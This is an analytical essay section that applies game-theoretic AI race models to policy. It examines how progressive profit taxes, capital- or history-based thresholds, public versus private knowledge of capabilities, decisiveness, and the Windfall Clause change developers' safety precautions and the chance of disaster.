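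Under a progressive tax, the winner and the loser can pay different average rates. Call these a_W and a_L, and go back to payoffs that consist only of money, with disaster worth 0. Enmity before tax is 1 − L/W. After tax it is

e = 1 − [(1 − a_L) × L] / [(1 − a_W) × W].

If the loser earns anything, enmity falls exactly when the winner's average tax rate is higher than the loser's (1 − a_L > 1 − a_W). A progressive tax meets this condition by definition, provided the two profits are far enough apart for the average rates to differ.

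Take a 50% tax on profit above a threshold of 20. A winner that earns 100 pays 40 and keeps 60, so its average rate is 40%. With a lead of 0.1, two races compare as follows:

| Loser's profit | Loser keeps | Loser's average rate | Enmity before tax | Enmity after tax | Safety before tax | Safety after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 50 | 37.5% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

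Enmity falls by a sixth in both rows, though the absolute drop is much larger in the top row. The leader's safety is Δ/e, so it rises by a fifth in both. The absolute gain in safety is larger in the race that was safer to begin with.

The two proportions match because the tax is equivalent to a flat 50% tax plus a credit of 10 for every firm that earns at least 20. A firm loses the credit in a disaster, along with everything else. The credit therefore acts like an untaxed disaster loss of 10, making disaster worse compared with both winning and losing.

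The position of the threshold matters too. These are the results of a 50% tax when the winner earns 100:

| Threshold | Enmity if the loser earns 20 | Enmity if the loser earns 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The best threshold equals the loser's profit. A lower threshold taxes some of the loser's profit as well, and a higher one leaves some of the winner's extra profit untaxed. A legislator would have to set the threshold years before anyone knew how profitable second place would be. But the table shows that every threshold between 0 and the winner's profit does at least some good.

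Avi-Yonah proposes an 80% tax on profits above $10 billion to curb monopolies. If profits below that level are untaxed, a runner-up that would earn $100 billion by winning and $10 billion by losing would keep $28 billion if it won and all $10 billion if it lost. Its enmity would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would rise from 0.22 to 0.31. The chance of disaster would still be 69%, even though the tax would take 72% of the winner's profit.

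Setting the tax threshold at the loser's profit also avoids the problem with power and fame. Such a tax lowers the payoff from winning without changing the payoffs from losing or disaster, so it reduces enmity whenever losing is better than disaster. In the earlier example with an untaxed benefit of 100, a flat 50% tax raised enmity from 0.75 to 0.83. A 50% tax only on profit above 50, the loser's profit, would instead lower it from 0.75 to 0.71.

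No profit tax can make the race safer if losing and disaster are both worth nothing to a developer. Enmity is then 1 whatever tax the winner pays, because the runner-up has nothing to lose by risking disaster. To make it safer, the government would have to give losers something, or developers would have to fear disaster for reasons other than money.

A tax with progressive brackets can also be proportional for large firms. From 1993 to 2017, the United States charged 15% on a corporation's first $50,000 of profit and had a top rate of 35%. Avi-Yonah points out that Congress never adjusted the brackets for inflation, so nearly all corporate profit faced the top rate. At the official rates, firms with $1 billion and $10 billion in profit would both have paid an average of 35%, so the tax was proportional for a race between AI companies. The United States dropped the brackets in 2017 and now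 charges a flat 21%.

### Taxing the leader and taxing the runner-up

When every team knows every team's capability, the runner-up's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. A tax that falls only on the leader therefore doesn't change the leader's safety.

In this example, a 50% tax on profit above 20 applies to different firms. Winning is worth 100 to each firm, losing is worth 20, and the lead is 0.2.

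| Who pays the tax | Leader's enmity | Runner-up's enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Leader only | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Runner-up only | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

A tax on the leader alone makes the leader more relaxed about losing, but it leaves the runner-up just as tempted to overtake.

When both firms face the tax, all the revenue comes from the leader, because the runner-up loses and earns too little to owe anything. Yet the improvement in safety comes entirely from the tax that the runner-up would have paid if it had won. The tax therefore makes the race safer only if the runner-up expects to pay it after winning. Otherwise, the government may collect a lot of money from the leader without improving safety.

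This is a practical problem when the competing companies are in different countries. In this model, if the leader were American and the runner-up Chinese, an American tax on American companies only would not affect the leader's safety, but a Chinese tax on the runner-up's winnings would make the leader more careful.

A country could tax a foreign runner-up by taxing companies according to where their customers are. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, describe a version in which a government taxes a share of a multinational's worldwide excess profit equal to the country's share of the company's sales. Suppose the runner-up would make 40% of its sales in the taxing country if it won the race. A 50% tax on 40% of its profit above 20 would cost it 16, which would lower its enmity to 0.76 and raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.26. The gain is small because the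 country cannot tax most of the prize. Hebous and colleagues also warn that a country that did this alone would probably infringe existing tax treaties.

With more than two firms, exempting smaller competitors from the tax could limit its benefit. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and 0.25 ahead of the third firm, and both pursuers have an enmity of 0.8. The leader can raise its safety to 0.25 before it tempts the runner-up and to 0.31 before it tempts the third firm. A tax that cut the runner-up's enmity to 0.5 would raise the first limit to 0.4. But if the third firm were exempt, the leader would still have to stop at 0.31.

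These results depend on firms knowing exactly who is ahead. When firms are unsure, each firm's own enmity can affect how careful it is, so a tax on the eventual winner may also affect safety.

### Average rates under real tax laws

A country's official tax rates do not show whether a winner would pay a higher average rate than a loser, because allowances, losses and avoidance can make a flat tax progressive or remove the progressivity from one that has it. The most important comparison is between what the runner-up would pay if it won and what it would pay if it lost.

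A tax with a flat official rate can work like a progressive tax because of how it treats losses. Gentry and Hubbard (2005), in *"Success Taxes," Entrepreneurial Entry, and Innovation*, explain that a corporation with a loss does not necessarily get a refund. It can use the loss to reduce its tax bill in other years, but only within a limited period and if it has enough profit in those years. Successful firms can therefore face a higher rate than unsuccessful ones.

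In a race, the treatment of losses matters more after a disaster than after an ordinary defeat. Suppose winning brings a profit of 100, losing brings a loss of 20 and disaster wipes out an investment of 50. With a flat 50% tax and a lead of 0.2:

| Relief for losses | Winning | Losing | Disaster | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | −20 | −50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Full refund for every loss | 50 | −10 | −25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
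| No relief | 50 | −20 | −50 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Relief only for firms that survive | 50 | −10 | −50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A full refund makes the tax neutral again, because the government shares the cost of the disaster. The safest arrangement lets a defeated firm claim tax relief for its losses but denies it to a firm ruined by a disaster. Although they weren't designed for this purpose, rules that let firms carry losses forward come close to this arrangement, because a ruined firm has no later profits to set its losses against.

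Ramzanali describes Anthropic, a leading AI lab, as unprofitable, but Mowshowitz calls it profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He attributes a reported loss of $80 billion to an accounting revaluation as the company's stock rose. Cash flow is not the same as taxable profit, so Anthropic could have positive cash flow and still owe no corporate income tax.

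Excess profits taxes are more direct evidence that a tax can take a larger share from very profitable firms. Hebous and colleagues report that 22 countries adopted some form of excess profits tax early in the First World War. In Britain, the average return on equity before tax rose from 10.14% in 1910–1914 to 25.78% in 1915–1918. After tax, it rose only from 9.77% to 14.8%, so taxes took about two thirds of the increase. These figures show that a government has taxed exceptional profits heavily, though they compare two periods rather than winners with losers.

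Many of these taxes used a threshold that varied by firm rather than a fixed sum of money. Canada's 1916 tax took 25% of profits above 7% of a firm's capital, while other governments compared profits with what the firm had earned before the war. The British tax let a firm use whichever of the two standards was larger.

A profit tax with a threshold that depends on capital could reduce enmity in a race. Suppose the runner-up has capital of 500 and pays a 50% tax on profit above 8% of capital, or 40. It pays 30 if it wins and earns 100, and nothing if it loses and earns 20, so its enmity falls from 0.80 to 0.71. But this result depends on the firm having the same capital whether it wins or loses. If its capital would be only 100 after losing, its threshold would be 8 and it would pay 6. Its average tax rate would then be 30% in both cases, and its enmity would stay at 0.80.

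A threshold that depends on past profits favours established companies. If the runner-up used to earn 60 a year, a 50% tax on any profit above that would cost it 20 if it won and nothing if it lost, and its enmity would fall to 0.75. A start-up that had never made a profit would have a threshold of zero and pay 50% of its profit whether it won or lost, so the tax would not change its enmity.

The largest firms can also face lower effective rates of ordinary corporate tax, meaning tax as a share of profit. *Effective Tax Rates, Firm Size and the Global Minimum Tax* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2024) examines company tax returns from 16 countries in Africa, Latin America and Europe. Effective rates rise with a firm's revenue up to about the ninth decile and then usually decline. On average, the rate for the largest 1% of firms is 2.2 percentage points lower than for the rest of the top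 tenth, mainly because the largest firms use tax credits and income exemptions more. Smaller firms have lower rates partly because they make losses more often.

A difference of 2.2 points has little effect on enmity. If a firm would pay 20% after winning and 22.2% after losing, the tax would raise its enmity from 0.8 to about 0.806. The 16 countries do not include the United States or China, and even the loser of an AI race might be among the largest 1% of firms. Still, the pattern suggests that growth alone does not guarantee a higher average tax rate.

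In the United States, the effective rates for individual technology companies are much further below the official one. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against an official 21%. If a runner-up expected to pay 2.4% after winning and the full 21% after losing, its enmity would rise from 0.80 to 0.84. There is no particular reason to expect exactly that, because a loser might keep its tax breaks too. But Congress could not assume that a higher official rate on large profits would produce a higher effective one.

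Profit shifting is a more serious problem. A multinational can reduce its tax by reporting its profits in countries with low rates. Hebous and colleagues find that the locations of multinationals' excess profits are consistent with this practice, and they stress that patents, trademarks and other intangible assets are easy to move and hard to price. A winning AI company would presumably earn much of its extra profit from software and patents, so it might be able to shift a larger share of its profit than a loser could.

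Suppose the winner moves 60 of its 100 in profit to a country with no tax, while the loser moves none of its 20. A flat 50% tax then costs the winner 20 and the loser 10, and enmity rises from 0.80 to 0.88. If the tax applies only to profit above 20, the winner pays 10 and the loser pays nothing, and enmity falls slightly to 0.78. Avoidance makes the flat tax harmful but only weakens the benefit of the tax with a threshold.

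A flat tax and a tax with a threshold also differ if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore the law. Bova and colleagues note, in discussing the Windfall Clause, that a firm with a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. If the winner paid nothing and the loser still paid a flat 50%, enmity would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. With a threshold at the loser's profit, the loser would owe nothing either, and enmity would stay at 0.8.

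Companies can also respond to a threshold by reorganising. Faivre and Cen list distortions around thresholds and corporate restructuring among the drawbacks of AI taxes. A winner with a profit of 100 could divide itself into five companies that each earned 20 and escape the tax. Avi-Yonah regards break-ups as an advantage of a high top rate because they would reduce monopoly power. But if the same people owned all five companies, the race would be as dangerous as it was without the tax.

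Hebous and colleagues mention another form of avoidance, in which a profitable company merges with one that makes losses. In a race, the winner could merge with the loser. If the loser has unused losses of 40, a winner that can set them against profits taxed at 50% saves 20. It might pay the loser's owners part of that saving, which would make losing less bad for them and so reduce their enmity. Laws that prevent such mergers protect the government's revenue, but they would also prevent this reduction in enmity.

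The people who control AI companies often receive their reward as a rise in the value of their shares. A profit tax still affects them indirectly, because investors should pay less for a company if they expect it to keep less of its profit. But Gentry and Hubbard note that entrepreneurs can take some of their reward as capital gains, which governments tend to tax more lightly than ordinary income. If founders would receive capital gains after winning but mainly a salary after losing, their average personal tax rate could be lower when they won, which would increase their enmity.

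A government could instead tax share value directly. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes that AI firms pay a tax in newly issued shares, which would go into a public trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a similar public fund, which would receive half the shares in big AI companies. LPE Project gives an estimated value of $7 trillion for that stake.

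If every competitor handed over half its shares before the race was decided, the original owners would keep half the value of winning and half the value of losing. For owners who cared only about money and would have nothing after a disaster, enmity would stay at 0.8, as under any other proportional tax. If only the winner handed over half its shares, once its value passed a threshold, the original owners would keep 50 from winning and 20 from losing, and enmity would fall to 0.6. Founders who hold control through a special class of share could keep it under either version.

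## How the effect depends on what teams know about capabilities

The leader's safety is Δ/e only if every team knows every team's capability. Real AI companies know less. They can study each other's released models, but, as Fudenberg and Koh note, their internal capabilities are often private. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the 2013 model for two other cases, one where teams know nobody's capability and one where they know only their own. Lower enmity reduces the danger in both cases, but by very different amounts, so the value of a tax depends on what the teams know.

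### Teams that know nobody's capability

In the no-information case, a team does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations had a clear idea of their resources and knowledge but did not know how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. They therefore could not tell how quickly they would develop it.

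Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the team was behind its best rival by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains it es. On average the cut therefore gains it

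ε × es/μ.

But the team might have won anyway, and its victory is now riskier by ε. That costs it ε/n on average. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8, each team's safety is 0.31.

### Teams that know only their own capability

In the private-information case, a team can match its safety to its own capability, x. Take two teams and suppose that both choose a fixed fraction k of their capability, so that s = kx and their scores are (1 − k)x. If a team cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes any rival whose capability exceeds its own by less than ε/(1 − k). Its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)μ), and each extra win is worth ekx. Without the cut it would have won with probability x/μ, so the added risk costs it εx/μ. Setting the gain equal to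 the cost gives

ek/(1 − k) = 1,

so k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, and the same steps lead to

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.8, each of two teams takes precautions equal to 56% of its capability. Strong teams are the careful ones, because they will probably win and so have more to lose from a risky AI. A weak team seldom wins, so it gives up little by cutting corners.

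These three races, all with two teams and an enmity of 0.8, show how the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

| Capabilities | Know nothing | Know their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Full knowledge of capabilities helps in the top row, where the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful, but does great harm in the middle row, where two strong teams learn that they are almost equally capable.

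### The average chance of disaster

An outsider who does not know the capabilities has to average over all the races that might occur. When μ is low, this is simple. The best team's capability averages nμ/(n + 1) and its lead averages μ/(n + 1), so we can put those averages into the formulas for safety. When μ is higher, some winners reach full safety, and the averages need the longer expressions on the right:

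| Teams know | Chance of disaster at low μ | Chance of disaster at higher μ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) | 0, if μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ], if μ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Every capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ], if μ ≥ e |

The danger is never greatest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information and describe it as an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information.

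At low μ, full knowledge does harm because teams that know nothing behave like a leader whose lead is μ/n, while the average lead is only μ/(n + 1). With two teams and μ = 0.5, they act as if the leader were ahead by 0.25, but the true average is 0.17. Full knowledge has another disadvantage when μ is higher. A leader that is far ahead cannot go beyond full safety, so races with very large leads do not make up for the close ones.

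Neither private nor public information is always safer. If μ is below e and enmity is below 1, public information is safer for any number of teams, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can take many more precautions than one that knows only its own capability and has to allow for a rival just behind it. At high μ, private information is safer. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if all n teams have low capability, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, danger requires only that the runner-up be close to the leader, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and a μ of 5, the risk is 4.3% with private information and 15.1% with public information. Doubling μ cuts the private-information risk to about a quarter and the public-information risk to about half.

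With two teams, the 2013 formulas make public information the more dangerous case once μ exceeds 1.44 at an enmity of 0.9, 1.67 at 0.5, and 4.07 at 0.1. A formula printed by Emery-Xu and colleagues would put the threshold at an enmity of 0.9 at 2.84 instead. That looks like a mistake, because a chart in their August 2023 manuscript marks the two cases as equal at 1.44.

Private information also changes how adding teams affects the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 78% to 86%. At a μ of 5, it lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With public information, the same change at a μ of 5 raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone.

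Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They doubt that anyone could do much to control whether teams share, and they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Knowledge can also affect the race in ways left out of models where teams choose their safety level only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may race forever if they are slow to detect that a rival has stopped.

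### What a tax does in each case

The tax figures here are again this text's own calculation. They put the enmity that remains after tax into the 2013 formulas.

All three formulas depend on the payoffs only through e. A proportional tax that leaves enmity unchanged therefore leaves the risk unchanged too, whatever the teams know. A tax with a threshold is different. In the invented race used earlier, winning is worth 100, losing 20 and disaster 0, and a 50% tax on profit above 20 lowers enmity from 0.80 to 0.67. With two teams and a μ of 0.5, different rates give these chances of disaster:

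| Tax on profit above 20 | Enmity | Know nothing | Know both | Know their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 68.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 12.5% | 46.3% | 74.1% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0% | 7.5% | 67.9% |

The 50% tax lowers the risk by 6.3 percentage points if the teams know nothing about capabilities, by 4.2 if they know both capabilities, and by only 1.5 if each knows only its own. In the first two cases, safety is inversely proportional to enmity, e, so the tax, which cuts enmity by a sixth, raises average safety by a fifth. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, safety is inversely proportional to 1 + e. The tax lowers that sum only from 1.80 to 1.67, so average safety rises by 8%.

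Ignorant teams respond most to the tax in this example partly because μ is low. At a μ of 5, they already take every precaution, so the 50% tax cannot make them any safer. The tax still lowers the risk from 15.1% to 12.7% if the teams know both capabilities, and from 4.3% to 3.7% if each knows only its own.

Knowledge also affects which firms a government needs to tax. Taxing only the leader does not improve safety when both capabilities are public, as shown earlier, but taxing either firm does when nobody knows who is ahead. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.8, μ is 0.5, and only one of them faces the 50% tax. Each firm chooses the safety level at which its gain from a small further cut in safety equals its loss. Solving these two conditions numerically gives a safety of 0.36 for the taxed firm and 0.34 for the untaxed one, up from 0.31 for both. The untaxed firm becomes more careful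 because its rival is now slower and losing to a safer rival is less dangerous.

The chance of disaster in this race is 65.0%, so taxing one firm brings more than half the benefit of taxing both. A country that could tax only its own companies would therefore be more likely to make the race safer if it taxed them early, before anyone knew who was ahead.

### A risk that does not go away

When each team knows only its own capability (the right-hand column of the table), even a 99% tax leaves a risk of 67.9%, and the risk approaches two thirds as enmity approaches 0. This is odd because at an enmity of exactly 0, a team values a safe loss as much as a safe win, so if both teams take full precautions, neither has any reason to cut them.

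The algebra is not at fault. Full safety for everyone is not an equilibrium at any enmity above 0, because of the weakest team. A team with a capability of 0 never wins against a fully careful rival, so cutting its own safety costs it nothing. Suppose it cuts its safety by a. It now wins with probability a/μ, and a win is worth 1 − a instead of the 1 − e it would get from losing. Its gain is

(a/μ) × (e − a),

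which is positive for any cut smaller than e. Once the weakest teams have cut their safety, slightly stronger ones have a reason to follow, even if they hardly care about winning, because they would rather win than let a more reckless team win. The process ends only when the weakest possible team takes no precautions and every other team's safety is at or below its capability. With a μ of 0.5, no team then goes beyond half of full safety, however low enmity is.

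But when enmity (e) is low, the incentive that starts this process is tiny. The weakest team's best cut in safety is half of e. At an enmity of 0.01 and a μ of 0.5, it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.995, which raises its expected payoff by 0.00005. Only teams with a capability below 0.01, or one in fifty, have any reason to cut safety while the others are fully careful. A real company seems unlikely to notice such a small incentive, and its competitors seem unlikely to all expect it to act on it. At an enmity of 0.8 and the same μ, the weakest team's best cut raises its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.52, so the process is much more likely to start.

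The private-information formula is therefore most believable when enmity is high, and it gives a reasonable account of why rivals who know only their own strength might run large risks. It is least believable when enmity is close to 0, so it is not good evidence that a tax that nearly eliminated enmity would leave a two-in-three chance of disaster.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the model's payoffs and its trade-off between speed and safety, but add luck. They limit the race to two states and calculate each state's chance of winning with the formula given earlier for a frontrunner and a laggard. The lead is now the difference between the two scores, and decisiveness, m, replaces 1/σ.

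A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if it is 10 and 88% if it is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Adding luck to the race removes the oddity, because even the weakest team then has something to lose by reducing safety. With a μ of 0.5 and an m of 10, a fully careful team with no capability still beats a fully careful rival about 14% of the time. If enmity is below about 0.14, a team loses more than it gains from a small cut in safety, so full safety for everyone is an equilibrium. With an m of 100, enmity has to be below about 0.014. The persistent two-thirds risk therefore depends on the race involving no luck at all. In a race with some luck, the effect of the 50% tax in the private-information case is probably also larger than 1.5 points.

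The greatest change comes when capabilities are public and the two teams are level. In the 2013 model their safety is 0 at any enmity above 0. With luck, a small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by εm/4, and each extra win is worth es. The team already had an even chance of winning, so the cut costs it ε/2. These balance at

s = 2/(me).

At an enmity of 0.9, two evenly matched teams choose a safety level of 0.11 when m is 20, 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. Cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, so teams have less reason to do it.

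Luck raises safety less when each team knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that a team then does not know whether the race is close, and its chance of winning changes only slowly as decisiveness starts to fall, so it raises its safety slowly too. Their simulation fixes one team's capability at 0.5, varies the other's, and compares a race without luck (infinite m) with one where m is 5. Adding luck raises the winner's expected safety a great deal when both capabilities are public, even if the teams are equally capable, but much less when capabilities are private.

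Changing m can reverse whether public or private information is more dangerous. In the article's main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when m is above 6. Below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer, because teams that are far apart in capability compete less hard and teams that are close cut their safety less drastically. As m approaches 0, every team takes full precautions whatever it knows. As m grows without limit, the risks with public and private information both approach 49.5%, because the 2013 formulas happen to give the same answer at these values of enmity and μ.

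At every m, teams that know nothing about capabilities are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own. In this example, the article's formula gives two teams that know nothing a risk of about 1% if m is 5 and 11% if m is 10, rising towards 20% in the 2013 limit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that the information hazard from teams learning about each other exists only in highly decisive races. But an m of 6 is not very extreme. At that level, a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, while a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. Nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't tell from this result whether the AI race is decisive enough to create the hazard. The article suggests that m is low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a new version of an old one.

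Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive and that the American government began to prioritize speed over safety even more. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities might help at first but do harm later.

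### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases from the Cold War era:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate knowledge can also intensify a race. After the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made it obvious that the United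 States was slightly behind, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had allowed to drift. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

These examples make the mechanisms easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for the model. There is only one case for each combination, and other explanations are possible. For instance, countries that stay out of the nuclear race also fear international retaliation. The missile race involved a false belief about who was ahead, whereas teams in the model's private-information case are uncertain but not mistaken about the odds. Most of the cases concern whether or how quickly a country built a weapon, while the model concerns how much safety teams give up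 along the way.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams take fewer precautions when the loser's conduct also affects the risk. With private information, however, weak teams become somewhat more careful when enmity is below 1, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. The riskiest teams are then those of moderately high capability, which win more often than weak ones. With public information, the equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so the results come from simulations. At an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the risk rises steadily as the loser's share of influence grows towards a half, whether m is 5 or 10. In another simulation, with a μ of 0.72, a highly decisive race in which winner and loser have nearly equal influence becomes extremely dangerous even at fairly low enmity.

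A risky loser does not make a tax less useful, at least when the teams know nothing. With two teams, and with γ as the winner's share of influence over the risk, safety in that case is

s = (μ/2) × [1/e − (1 − γ)].

A tax changes only 1/e, so it adds the same amount to safety whatever the loser's influence, as long as safety stays below 1. With a μ of 0.5 and equal influence for winner and loser, lowering enmity from 0.80 to 0.67 reduces the chance of disaster from 81.3% to 75.0%. This 6.3-point reduction is the same as when only the winner's precautions count, but the race is much more dangerous than in that case, both before and after the tax.

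## Where the tax revenue goes

The tax calculations so far assumed that firms gain nothing from the revenue. In practice, the way the revenue is spent may leave a firm that loses the race better or worse off. The most detailed attempt to include that spending in a race model concerns the Windfall Clause, which is similar to a tax but voluntary.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits, and that they sign it while such profits are still unlikely. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, but the brackets are based on a firm's annual profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

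| Profit as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and donates $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. They found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket.

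They argue for the clause mostly on grounds of fairness and stability, because it would help people who lose their jobs to AI, spread the wealth and smooth the transition. Bova and colleagues were surprised to find that it could also make the race safer.

### Donations in the race model

Bova and colleagues start from the 2013 model, in which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − e and a disaster 0. They add a rule that the winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize. Every firm values the causes that receive the money at 1 − e_wc, where e_wc is the firm's donation enmity. Donation enmity ranges from 0, where giving the money away is as good as keeping the prize, to 1, where it is no better than a disaster.

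If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − e_wc) = 1 − τ × e_wc

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc).

The value of the donations appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the payoff gap is e(1 − τ). Dividing the gap by the winner's payoff gives what Bova and colleagues treat as the new, effective enmity:

effective enmity = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc).

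If enmity is 0.8, the winner gives away half the prize and the lead is 0.2, the results are:

| Donation enmity | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff | Payoff gap | Effective enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

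The clause halves the payoff gap however the money is spent. If the firms don't value the donations, the clause is as neutral as a proportional tax. If they do, both firms have more to lose in a disaster, so the runner-up is less willing to take risks.

Tax revenue in this model likewise lowers enmity only to the extent that the losing firms value what the government buys with it. Spending can help even when the loser would otherwise get nothing, a case in which taxing the winner's profit alone did not help. With an enmity of 1, a τ of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.5, effective enmity is 0.67.

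Nobody has measured donation enmity, and for a selfish firm it is probably close to 1. If a fund shared $488 billion equally among eight billion people, each would get $61, too little to matter to the founder of an AI company. A low donation enmity therefore requires some altruism. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) provides a little evidence of altruism. It reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 stock market debut. But people may value donations to causes they choose much more than spending by a government or a competitor.

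The formula may understate what a progressive tax would do. It multiplies the loser's payoff by 1 − τ, as if the loser lived off the part of the prize that the winner keeps. That suits a loser that owns shares in the winner, but a loser with a separate business would keep all of its 0.2, because it earns too little to owe anything. Effective enmity would then be

(e − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc),

or 0.4 instead of 0.53 at a donation enmity of 0.5. Even if firms placed no value on the donations, it would be 0.6.

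The schedule sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues is much weaker than a τ of 0.5. The firm that earns $5 trillion gives away only about a tenth of its profit. This lowers enmity from 0.80 to 0.76 in Bova and colleagues' formula if donation enmity is 0.5.

### When firms would sign

A firm that did not sign the clause could benefit from a safer race and still keep the whole prize if it won. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

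Under the strongest clause, the winner gives away the whole prize (τ = 1). Firms no longer care who wins, so effective enmity is 0 and the leader takes every precaution. Each firm is certain to get 1 − e_wc, and it will sign if that is at least what it expects from a race without the clause.

If firms sign early, before they know anyone's capability, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Without the clause, a firm expects

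average safety × [1 − e(n − 1)/n].

In Bova and colleagues' main example, there are two firms, μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. Average safety is 0.77, so each firm expects 0.77 × 0.75, or 0.58. It will sign away the entire prize if its donation enmity is no more than 0.42. Putting other values into the same formulas shows how this limit rises in more dangerous races:

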